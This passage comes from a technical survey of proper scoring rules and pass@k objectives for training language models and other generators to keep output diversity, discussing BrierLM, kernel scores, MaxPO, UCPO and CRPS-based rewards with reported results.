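Exact matching again scores the collapsed model higher, but the two-sample score ranks the faithful one higher, 0.52 to 0.20. The match rates in the middle columns are also useful on their own. A faithful model's samples match each other as often as they match the real text, so a model whose samples match each other much more often is overconfident. Equal rates don't prove that a model is faithful, because a model that splits its probability evenly among the possible outputs also has equal rates.

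For a single context, the score is 1 if at least one sample matches the text, 0 if both are wrong in different ways, and −1 if both make the same mistake. Its average is therefore pass@2 minus the probability that both samples make the same mistake. As with other fair scores, the result from a single context means little. In the example, the faithful model's score has a standard deviation of 0.85 per context, so it takes about 10,000 independent contexts to bring the standard error below 0.01. Drawing more samples per context and averaging over all pairs also reduces the noise.

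### BrierLM

Scoring only the first token of each chunk would ignore the other three. Shao and colleagues therefore also compare runs of two, three and four tokens, and treat each run as a single outcome that either matches or doesn't. They call the average score for runs of $n$ tokens Brier-$n$ and combine the four averages into

$$\text{BrierLM} = 100 \left( \text{Brier-1} \times \text{Brier-2} \times \text{Brier-3} \times \text{Brier-4} \right)^{1/4}.$$

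This geometric mean follows BLEU, a standard machine translation score. A 10% improvement has the same weight at every length, even though the scores for longer runs are much smaller. A faithful model has the best expected value on all four parts, so it also has the best BrierLM.

The formula's geometric mean no longer makes sense when one of the four parts is negative, which can happen when a model lacks diversity. For example, if 100 four-token runs are equally likely, a faithful model has an expected Brier-4 of 0.01, but a model that spreads its samples evenly over only 40 of them gets $2 \times 0.01 - 0.025 = -0.005$. Anyone who uses the measure to look for diversity collapse should therefore report the four parts separately.

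BrierLM also works for ordinary language models, so Shao and colleagues could compare it with cross-entropy. Across models and training checkpoints, the two had a correlation of −0.966 and a rank correlation of −0.991 (negative because lower cross-entropy is better). This strongly supports using BrierLM to track initial training. But the comparison covered only ordinary models trained on cross-entropy. The two measures could disagree about a model that post-training has narrowed, because cross-entropy sets no limit on the penalty for a continuation that the model has almost ruled out, while the Brier score does.

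Matches between samples can also replace the temperature setting, which normally requires probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1/2 means choosing each chunk with probability proportional to $P(x)^2$, and drawing pairs of samples until the two in a pair match does this exactly. Shao and colleagues used a faster approximation based on large batches. Larger batches made CALM more accurate and less diverse, with nearly the same trade-off as lowering the temperature of an ordinary model with an equal BrierLM score.

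### Training on distances

BrierLM is hard to use as CALM's training loss because, like WeatherCraft's score for sampled tokens, it does not change smoothly with the model's parameters. Shao and colleagues instead train on the fair energy score, which depends smoothly on the distances between lists of numbers. For each chunk, they draw eight samples from the model and 100 versions of the target. They can draw many versions of the target because the autoencoder represents each chunk as a range of nearby lists that all stand for the same tokens.

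| Model samples per chunk | BrierLM | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.37 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 4.53 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 4.70 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 4.72 | 1.13 |

The fair score gives the right incentive at all four sizes, so the gain from extra samples probably comes from less noisy gradients. Extra targets also helped. BrierLM was 4.50 with a single target per chunk.

In the main experiments, a CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72 and an ordinary model with 281 million scored 6.05, but CALM needed 44% less computation to train and 34% less to run. The largest CALM model, with 1.82 billion parameters, scored 8.53 against 8.98 for an ordinary model with 849 million, and needed 13% less computation to train and 37% less to run. CALM's score was thus about 5% worse in both pairs. The savings come from grouping tokens into chunks. With one token per chunk, CALM needed more computation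 than an ordinary model and performed worse. The energy score makes it possible to train CALM without probabilities. It also led to a better final BrierLM score than two alternatives, diffusion and flow matching, which build each output in many small steps.

In *ESP*, Makabe, Kim and Matsushita (2026) train robot controllers on the same kind of loss, the fair energy score in Ferro's form, computed on eight sampled actions. A robot often has several valid actions in one situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. As with the storm and the two towns, training on squared error pushes the output towards the average, which here leads straight into the obstacle. Feeding random numbers into the network does not help, because under squared error any variation in the output adds to the loss.

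The first test of the method used artificial data with two equally likely branches and measured how many outputs landed close to either one. The second test used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Training method | Network passes per action | Outputs near a branch | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.7% | – |
| Closest of eight samples | 1 | 91.9% | 86.6% |
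| Fair energy score | 1 | 96.2% | 91.8% |
| Flow matching | 10 | 97.1% | 89.1% |

The second method compares eight samples with the demonstration and trains only the closest, much as pass@8 gives credit for one success regardless of seven failures. It produced more stray outputs between the branches. The energy score's lead over flow matching on LIBERO is suggestive at best, since each method had only three training runs and results varied by more than a point between them. Its speed advantage is clearer. Generating an action took 3.35 milliseconds with the energy score and 28.39 with flow matching, though with image and language processing included, the totals were 59 and 83 milliseconds. Each training step took almost four times as long with the energy score, but it needed only about a quarter as many steps to reach similar success on one group of tasks.

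None of these numbers directly measures whether the controller matches the demonstrated distribution, because a controller that always passed on the left would land near a branch every time and might complete every task. However, plots of the artificial data show outputs on both branches. In repeated attempts from identical starting positions, successful paths lay 2.12 cm apart on average with the energy score, 1.97 cm with the closest-of-eight method and 2.28 cm with flow matching. Makabe and colleagues give no such figure for the demonstrations, so it is unclear which spread was right.

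### Exact matching and long texts

In one of Shao and colleagues' smaller models, Brier-1 was 21.81 (on a scale of 100), Brier-2 was 6.88, Brier-3 was 2.59 and Brier-4 was 1.25. Over a whole paragraph, two samples almost never match each other or the reference. If a prompt has a million equally likely responses, a faithful model's expected score is one in a million, and a model that writes gibberish scores about zero. Distinguishing the two would take roughly 12 million prompts. A model that always gives the same response would still be easy to detect, because it would score close to −1. But a model that writes the same essay every time with a few words changed would score about zero, like the faithful model and the gibberish one.

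The obvious remedy is to give partial credit for similarity. Let $k(a, b)$ measure how similar two texts are, and score

$$k(x_1, y) + k(x_2, y) - k(x_1, x_2).$$

If $k$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, this is the exact-match score. For other choices of $k$, it is the two-sample form of a kernel score. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) points out that such a score needs only one reference text per prompt, which matters because most datasets contain only one.

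Some plausible similarity measures bring back the reward for collapse that the second sample was supposed to remove. Suppose a judge, perhaps another language model, scores a pair of texts 1 if they are similar and 0 if they are not. Text B is a compromise between A and C, so the judge scores it as similar to both, but A and C are not similar to each other. The real text is A half of the time and C the other half. A faithful model gets $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on average. A model that always writes B gets $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, even though the real text is never B.

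### The condition for strict propriety

The expected score of a faithful model exceeds that of a model with distribution $P$ by

$$\sum_a \sum_b \left(P(a) - Q(a)\right)\left(P(b) - Q(b)\right) k(a, b).$$

The score is proper if this sum is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive whenever $P$ and $Q$ differ. The sum is never negative if the measure turns each text into a list of features $\phi$ and takes the dot product of the lists, so that $k(a,b) = \phi(a) \cdot \phi(b)$. The sum is then the squared distance between the model's average features and the true average features. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) show in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* that the score is strictly proper exactly when no two distributions have the same average features. Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ that leaves the averages unchanged does not affect the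 score.

For a judge who answers yes or no, the first requirement means that the answers must sort texts into separate groups, with no text belonging to two groups as B does. The score is then a Brier score for the groups, and it protects only the spread of outputs across groups. If the groups are the final answers to a mathematics problem, the model can collapse onto one solution method for each answer without worsening its score.

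Scores based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, can miss differences between models in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose four texts have embeddings that point north, south, east and west. A model that writes the northern and southern texts equally often has the same average embedding, zero, as one that writes the eastern and western texts equally often. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between embeddings, the two models get the same score, although they have no text in common. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example for single tokens, in which two predictions have the same average embedding and therefore the same squared error, but their Brier losses on the tokens themselves are 0.27 and 0.57.

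Such cases are unavoidable whenever the number of possible texts exceeds the number of features by more than one, because the probabilities can then differ in more independent ways than the averages can. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) build a reinforcement learning reward from the same terms, with features taken from inside a language model. They suggest that so many features come close to identifying the distribution. That may hold for the differences that arise in practice, but it can't hold for all differences, since even eight tokens allow far more texts than any network has features. They also add cross-entropy to the loss, which makes the total strictly proper again, but cross-entropy requires a model that provides probabilities.

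CALM shows what can happen when a training score doesn't measure spread. The energy score raises distances to a power, normally 1, and is strictly proper for powers between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the spread terms cancel, and the score depends only on the distance between the model's average output and the target. When Shao and colleagues trained with powers from 1 to 1.75, BrierLM stayed between 4.30 and 4.70, but it was 0 with a power of 2.

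Scores that use the distances themselves, or a Gaussian function of them, avoid this problem. In the compass example, the energy score is 0.50 for the right pair of texts and 0.91 for the wrong pair (lower is better). The theory that Waghmare and Ziegel review implies that such scores are strictly proper for the distribution of embeddings, and for the texts too if no two texts have the same embedding. But if two proofs have nearly the same embedding, the score still gives almost no reward for producing both.

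The choice of similarity function may matter less when nobody trains on the score. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) used only the part of the score that measures similarity between samples to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. A Gaussian function of embedding distance did better than five existing measures of uncertainty, and cosine similarity gave similar results. But training can change a model in any way that does not lower its score, so a similarity function that misses some differences between outputs could be harmless in evaluation and still let diversity collapse during training.

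### What strict propriety leaves open

Even a strictly proper score can barely separate two very different distributions. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, no bounded kernel score can reliably distinguish all distributions that are far apart. Under exact matching, for example, if one model spreads its samples evenly over a million texts and another over a million different texts, their distributions do not overlap, but the sum of squared differences between their probabilities is only two in a million. A similarity measure makes some differences easier to detect and others harder, so the developer has to decide which ones matter.

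The guarantee also applies only to the best possible generator, and real training stops short of that. In *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) trained a diffusion model on artificial data with two clusters of outcomes. One cluster caused large losses for a decision maker and had 40% of the probability on average. When trained with the fair energy score alone, the model gave that cluster too little weight. Raeth and Ludwig point out that the score concentrates its training signal where data are common, regardless of how serious errors are.

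They then added the loss from the decision that the forecast would lead to, which moved the weight towards 40%. This loss is itself a proper score, but it gives the same score to all forecasts that lead to the same decision, and when they trained on it alone, the forecast distribution degenerated. Adding a proper score to a strictly proper one always gives a strictly proper total. A developer can emphasise a difference that matters, such as the choice of proof method, and still protect the other differences, as long as the strictly proper part has a noticeable effect on training.

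## Training language models to maximise pass@k

Reinforcement learning that rewards each correct output separately maximises pass@1, and the trained model can then fall behind its starting point when users make hundreds of attempts. A developer whose users can check their answers might therefore train for pass@k itself. On a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

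The gradient of the new objective is the ordinary gradient for that prompt, $\nabla_\theta\, p$, multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, the multiplier is 5.6 if the model solves the prompt 5% of the time, 1 at about 26%, 0.06 at 50%, and less than $10^{-6}$ at 90%. Training therefore shifts to the hard prompts and almost stops on the easy ones, where more training would mainly strengthen whichever solution the model already favours.

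### Estimating the gradient from rollouts

During training, $p$ is unknown, and updates must be computed from a few rollouts. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw exactly $k$ rollouts and give each one leave-one-out credit, the score of the whole set minus its score without that rollout. With right-or-wrong rewards, a rollout gets credit only if it is the only correct one. A group of eight contains exactly one correct rollout 39% of the time at $p=1/8$, but only 7% of the time at $p=0.01$ and 3% at $p=0.5$, so many groups provide no training signal.

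Subtracting the group's average credit from every rollout reduces the noise but changes the objective. Tang and colleagues show that it gives the gradient for sets of $k-1$ rollouts instead of $k$. Training with four rollouts therefore optimises pass@3, and training with two would optimise pass@1, which the method was meant to replace.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) draw $n$ rollouts, with $n$ at least $k$, and average over every set of $k$, as the unbiased estimate of pass@k does. In the version they used in their experiments, a rollout's credit is how much removing it lowers the score of the sets that contain it, on average. This uses the rollouts better, because a correct rollout can earn credit even when the group contains another correct rollout.

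Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that the credits are still biased, although the gradient is right on average. The credits are never negative, whereas advantages should average zero to keep the noise down. Subtracting the average credit of the other rollouts would make the gradient itself wrong, because each rollout also affects the others' credits as a competitor. Their method, MaxPO, removes a rollout from the group before calculating the average to subtract from its credit. The final advantage is the average score of the sets that contain the rollout minus the average score of the sets that don't.

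The table below gives the advantages of a correct and an incorrect rollout when there are eight rollouts and $k=4$. The pass@4 columns include the factor of $k$ from the gradient, so all columns are on the same scale.

| Correct out of 8 | Ordinary reward | Pass@4, Walder and Karkhanis | Pass@4, MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00, −0.14 | +4.00, 0 | +4.00, −0.57 |
| 2 | +0.86, −0.29 | +2.29, 0 | +1.71, −0.57 |
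| 3 | +0.71, −0.43 | +1.14, 0 | +0.57, −0.34 |
| 4 | +0.57, −0.57 | +0.46, 0 | +0.11, −0.11 |
| 5 | +0.43, −0.71 | +0.11, 0 | 0, 0 |

With five correct rollouts, every set of four contains at least one of them, so MaxPO has nothing left to improve.

Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $k=2$, the value at which pass@k rewards honest sampling on questions with two possible answers. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was higher than with Walder and Karkhanis's method, by 2.4% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen. An approximate measure of gradient noise was 77% lower for Llama. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive at very small $k$.

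*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had already derived a formula for advantages with right-or-wrong rewards. Takashiro and colleagues show that it gives the same advantages as MaxPO, apart from a constant and a division by the standard deviation of the sets' scores. They treat the difference as one of scale, but the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt, so the division changes the prompts' relative weights. In large groups with $k=8$, the multiplier for a prompt with $p=0.05$ is 89 times that for one with $p=0.5$ before the division and 12 times after it.

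### Graded rewards

Some rewards have more than two values, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Walder and Karkhanis extend their method to max@k, the expected best reward among $k$ rollouts. To estimate it from $n$ rollouts, they sort the rewards and weight each by the share of subsets of $k$ rollouts in which it is the highest. With eight rollouts and $k=4$, the highest reward gets half the weight, the next gets 29%, and the lowest three get none.

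Max@k encourages risk. In one toy problem, the outputs are numbers scattered around a mean that training controls. The reward is the square of the output up to 1 and zero beyond it. As $k$ grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because one good output makes up for several that exceed the limit. If a generator's rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a wider spread of rewards raises max@8 even when the average reward is no higher.

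### What pass@k training costs at one attempt

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on MATH, a set of competition problems, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each $k$, the version trained with that value had the highest pass@$k$. The table compares the versions trained with $k=1$ and $k=8$.

| Model | Training target | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Pass@1 | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
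| Gemma 2 9B | Pass@8 | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pass@1 | 51.2% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pass@8 | 48.6% | 59.0% | 61.9% |

A bonus for random word choices lowered Gemma's pass@1 by about as much and brought pass@16 to only 44.0%, so the gain does not come from randomness alone. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same problems with $k=4$ and report only a slight advantage over ordinary training, but significant gains on programming.

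*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* claims, more optimistically, that the wider exploration also improves single attempts. Lochab and colleagues later tested its method on three models and found the opposite. Average pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than with GRPO, and pass@64 was only 0.2 to 3.1 points higher, so the method is worse for someone who takes one answer. Lowering $k$ during training may avoid this loss, since Walder and Karkhanis report that doing so improved both measures. They also found that pass@k training made progress on hard problem sets where ordinary training had stalled.

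### Correct answers that are all alike

With a right-or-wrong reward, pass@k on a prompt depends only on $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, its pass@4 is 87% whether its correct answers use one method or ten. Training for pass@k can slow the loss of methods on easy prompts, but it does not reward the model for keeping them.

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that every objective based only on the probability of success, including pass@k, can fail when a user needs all the answers. Suppose a server goes down if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail, and an engineer wants a list of these causes. A model that always names every component has a perfect success rate, because the server goes down when everything breaks, but it identifies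 none of the causes. Tsui and colleagues instead credit each proposal with what the whole group of proposals would fail to establish without it.

Lochab and colleagues take a different route with Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Let $Z$ be the total probability of correct outputs, $q$ the model's distribution among them, and $u$ the distribution that makes them all equally likely. The objective is

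$$\log Z - \tau\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, q).$$

For any positive $\tau$, the only optimum produces every correct output equally often and no incorrect ones. In practice, UCPO keeps GRPO's total push towards the correct rollouts but splits only a fraction $1-\tau$ of it equally among them. It divides the rest in inverse proportion to their probabilities. If three correct rollouts have probabilities in the ratio 8:1:1 and $\tau = 0.5$, they get 20%, 40% and 40% of the push instead of a third each.

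This step is cruder than the theory. The probabilities of long solutions can differ by many orders of magnitude, so without some rescaling nearly all of the second part would go to the least likely rollout. The weights also apply to individual texts, whereas the account of collapse behind UCPO concerns groups of solutions that share a strategy, so a method that the model can word in many ways would count many times.

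Lochab and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics benchmarks. Each entry gives average pass@1 and then average pass@64.

| Model | GRPO | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8%, 74.8% | 35.1%, 77.9% | 39.7%, 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4%, 79.7% | 42.7%, 79.9% | 47.6%, 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1%, 68.4% | 28.8%, 71.1% | 33.9%, 73.2% |

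UCPO beats pass@k training on both measures for all three models. However, its lead over GRPO at 64 attempts comes from a few problems. For the second model, seven problems from the three small contest sets account for nearly all of the 3.6-point gain. A competing method that rewards uncertain word choices reached 83.1% with the same model.

Lochab and colleagues measured variety directly by calculating what fraction of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO, 0.187 with pass@k training and 0.215 with UCPO. Pass@k training hardly changed it, as the indifference argument predicts. Their other measure of variety, pass@64, depends only on how often the model succeeds on each problem, so it can't measure variety among correct solutions. UCPO's gain in pass@64 must come from solving more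 problems at least occasionally, perhaps because a method the model keeps using on one problem helps with another.

### Overtraining on solved problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the choice of training problems instead. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimate $p=1/8$ gives a pass@256 within $2\times10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256 but can still reduce the diversity of the model's outputs. This estimate ignores uncertainty about $p$, since a much harder problem can also occasionally produce one success in eight. But if all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is still 99.9%.

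Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Updating the model only on problems with no correct rollout raised pass@256 on harder benchmarks above the starting model's. These updates can only make wrong answers less likely, since there is no correct answer to reinforce.

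Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. After training, the model solved some of these, but it failed a larger number that it had solved before. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 attempts in a row 60% of the time and may then succeed by chance in the next test.

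Overtraining cannot fully explain the drop in pass@k. Making a model more reliable on a solved problem leaves pass@256 on that problem near 100%, so the losses must occur on other problems, which training affects through shared parameters. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes problems that start with equal success rates, which then diverge during training. Average pass@1 can then rise while pass@64 falls, as in Liu's example of algebra and geometry problems.

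Chen and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by the expected value of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ given its rollouts. They use $k=16$, which gives weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to problems with zero, one, two and three successes in eight rollouts. Problems with four or more successes get no update. Pass@k training uses the same multiplier, but its gradient is zero for a group with no correct rollout, whereas Bayesian Boundary Gating gives such groups the largest weight.

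| Pass@1, pass@256 | Starting model | GRPO | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5%, 96.2% | 77.5%, 93.0% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4%, 53.3% | 10.8%, 46.7% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

The method again loses some pass@1. It also includes an existing technique that reduces the weight of correct rollouts, and that technique alone kept pass@256 on AIME at 53.3%. Stopping early recovers some of the lost pass@256. With the existing technique, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on the Minerva problems from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 by 2.9 points.

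### Penalties that notice a lost solution

The usual KL penalty may let solutions disappear. It averages over the trained model's own outputs, so an abandoned solution soon drops out of the average. If the starting model uses two methods equally often and training eliminates one, the penalty approaches 0.69 and rises no further. The forward KL divergence averages over the starting model's outputs instead, so it grows without limit as the dropped method's probability approaches zero. It is 1.6 when that probability is 1% and 3.9 when it is 0.01%.

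Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested the forward divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the forward and reverse divergences. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. During training, the problems it nearly always solved get only the divergence penalty, calculated on stored answers from the starting model, and the others get only the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries on the Bird benchmark and tested it on both Bird and Spider. "Single" means one attempt that uses the most likely word at every step.

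| Training | Bird, single | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On Bird, the forward penalty was no better than the usual one, but it did better on tasks further from the training data. When Li and colleagues tested the query-trained models on mathematics problems, average pass@k was 48.5% with the usual penalty and 61.0% with the forward one, compared with 60.4% before training.

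The design makes it hard to attribute the results to the divergence alone, because the new methods also stop rewarding the model on problems it has mastered, which is itself the remedy for overtraining. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the penalty to all problems, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, above the starting model's score, but the single-attempt score fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

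Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, object that a KL penalty constrains the model even when its answers are correct. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the penalty to GRPO lowered average pass@1 from 48.7% to 44.5% and didn't improve pass@k at large k either. Their method constrains only incorrect rollouts, by moving probability towards the eight tokens to which the starting model gave the highest probability at that point, excluding the token actually chosen. On a sample of MATH problems, these eight included the next token of the reference solution 97% of the time, and the most likely token alone matched it 84% of the time.

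This raised Qwen's pass@1 to 50.7%. It also raised Qwen's average score with many attempts (16 or 256, depending on the benchmark) from 76.6% to 78.1%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the many-attempt average was 47.1%, better than GRPO's 43.8% but far below the starting model's 55.1%, so staying within the starting model's likely words evidently doesn't preserve all of that model's abilities.

### Matching training to the way answers are selected

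Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, generalise the multiplier to cases where users select an answer without a checker. They multiply the ordinary push by the derivative of $\tilde p$ with respect to $p$, where $\tilde p$ is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

For a majority vote, they approximate success as reaching a fixed number of votes. If the right answer needs five votes out of eight, the multiplier is 0.0015 at $p=0.05$, 2.2 at $p=0.5$ and 0.18 at $p=0.9$. Training for a vote therefore gives little weight to the very hard prompts that pass@k training favours, and more to prompts where the vote is close. Tang and colleagues' leave-one-out credit has a similar effect, because removing one rollout can change the winner only when the vote is close.

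Ousherovitch and Tewari applied the idea to supervised training of Mistral-7B on the answers to MATH problems. Optimising for 64 attempts lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5% and raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%. In reinforcement learning, a model optimised for 16 attempts reached 40.0% at pass@32, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. A model optimised for majority votes of four reached 23.0% in votes of 16, compared with 19.2%. Both figures in this last comparison have standard errors of nearly two points, so the difference is only suggestive.

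They also trained a protein model to maximise the reward of the best of several graded outputs. The task was to design a sequence that offsets a given protein's tendency to repel water. Ordinary training gave an average reward of 7.3 with one attempt and 8.9 for the best of 32. Training for the best of two gave 5.4 and 10.0. As with max@k in general, the model became less dependable but more useful to someone who can test many candidates.

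Matching the selection method serves the intended user, but it does not necessarily protect diversity, since vote accuracy never rewards spread.

### Pass@k as a diagnostic

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Yu that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. The gradient supports this view. On any single prompt, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary training gradient and differs only in size. It also provides no signal when every rollout fails, and exploration matters most on those prompts. At large $k$, pass@k also encourages a model that is unsure of the answer to spread its answers much more widely than its beliefs justify.

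The case against training on pass@k is weaker when users have a checker and a budget of $k$ attempts, because pass@k then measures exactly what they want. They would benefit from the gains at many attempts in these experiments. If the model will also serve other users, the losses at one attempt are a strong reason to measure pass@k but train on something else.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) uses pass@k to list the problems a model still fails after $k$ attempts, so that developers can see where more training data or a better method might help. For published comparisons, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, with both estimated from the same rollouts. A rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@64 together show a narrowing that neither would show alone.

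## Training language models on a score of the whole sample set

Pass@k training scores rollouts as a set, but the best set for pass@k generally does not have a spread that matches the model's uncertainty. A language model that predicts numbers can instead learn from the CRPS of several predictions for the same input, much as the weather models do.

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) call their version Distribution-Aware Reward. For each input, such as a piece of code, the model samples 12 rollouts that each end in one number, such as the memory the code will need. The training program computes the plug-in CRPS of the 12 numbers and negates it so that higher is better. If every rollout received this same score, the model would learn nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and every result would be zero.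 Each rollout instead receives leave-one-out credit, the score of all 12 minus the score of the other 11. The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on five datasets, two about the running time or memory use of programs and three about properties of molecules, such as solubility in water. They compared their reward, Distribution-Aware Reward, with supervised training on the correct numbers and with a reward of minus each rollout's squared error. The final prediction is the average of 32 samples. On KBSS, a dataset of running times for small graphics-processor programs, the rank correlation between this average and the true values was 0.66 with Distribution-Aware Reward, 0.61 with supervised training and 0.60 with squared error.

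The differences in calibration were larger. After recalibration, which rescaled each method's spread, the average error in the coverage of 90% intervals was 0.03 with Distribution-Aware Reward, 0.15 with supervised training and 0.42 with squared error. The table shows the CRPS (lower is better) and then the standard deviation of the samples before recalibration.

| Dataset | Supervised | Squared error | Distribution-Aware Reward |
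|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS (latency) | 0.307, 0.014 | 0.411, 0.001 | 0.339, 0.005 |
| APPS (memory) | 0.071, 2070 | 0.072, 0.002 | 0.070, 303 |
| ESOL (solubility) | 0.307, 0.171 | 0.296, 0.157 | 0.279, 0.255 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 0.460, 0.317 | 0.478, 0.179 | 0.420, 0.311 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505, 0.219 | 0.561, 0.056 | 0.498, 0.128 |

The squared-error reward gives the narrowest samples on every dataset, as expected, since it is highest when every rollout gives the same number. Distribution-Aware Reward keeps more spread, but usually less than supervised training. ESOL is the exception, but the supervised figure there looks doubtful because the paper gives 0.171 for three different statistics in that row.

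A more accurate model needs less spread, so narrower forecasts are not necessarily worse. On KBSS, however, the forecasts became about a third as wide as the supervised ones and their CRPS got worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult cases, and report that the CRPS ranking reverses when they leave out the worst 2%. This is only weakly reassuring, because most of the harm from overconfidence comes from a few bad misses, and leaving them out removes much of the evidence of it.

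### The plug-in bias

On average, leave-one-out credit follows the gradient of the score it is computed from. This is because the score of the other 11 rollouts does not depend on the twelfth, and Tsui and colleagues prove that subtracting any such quantity from a rollout's reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Here the credit is computed from the plug-in CRPS of 12 members, which gives spread only 11/12 of the proper weight. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, calling the objective "slightly conservative" about spread.

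For normal forecasts, the formula for the best spread gives 0.85 of the true spread with 12 rollouts and 0.63 with four. These figures are calculated, not measured on trained models. When Park and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, the rank correlation on KBSS was 0.59 with four, 0.65 with eight and 0.66 with 12 or 24. But they give no spread or coverage for these runs, and noisier gradients could also explain the lower correlation with four. Their coverage figures for 12 rollouts don't show whether the spread shrank either, because recalibration would undo a shrinkage that affects all forecasts equally.

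### Fair rewards for individual rollouts

A fair version needs no leave-one-out calculation. Suppose $K$ rollouts for the same prompt end in the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_K$, and the outcome is $y$. Reward each rollout with minus its distance from the outcome plus its average distance from the other rollouts:

$$r_i = -|x_i - y| + \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} |x_i - x_j|.$$

To find the expected update, multiply $r_i$ by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ of rollout $i$ and average. The first term gives the gradient of $-\mathbb{E}|X-y|$, as with any ordinary reward. The average distance between two rollouts, $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, depends on the model twice, once through each rollout. By symmetry, each contributes half of its gradient, and the reward for rollout $i$ picks up only the half that comes from rollout $i$. Hence

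$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right] = \nabla_\theta \left( -\mathbb{E}|X-y| + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}|X-X'| \right) = -\nabla_\theta\, \text{CRPS}.$$

The factor of one half in the CRPS thus appears by itself, and the gradient is unbiased for any $K \ge 2$.

For discrete answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, reward a match with the outcome and subtract the share of other rollouts that give the same answer:

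$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{a_i = y\} - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a_i\}.$$

If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $P(a)$, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \right] = \nabla_\theta \left( P(y) - \tfrac12 \sum_a P(a)^2 \right),$$

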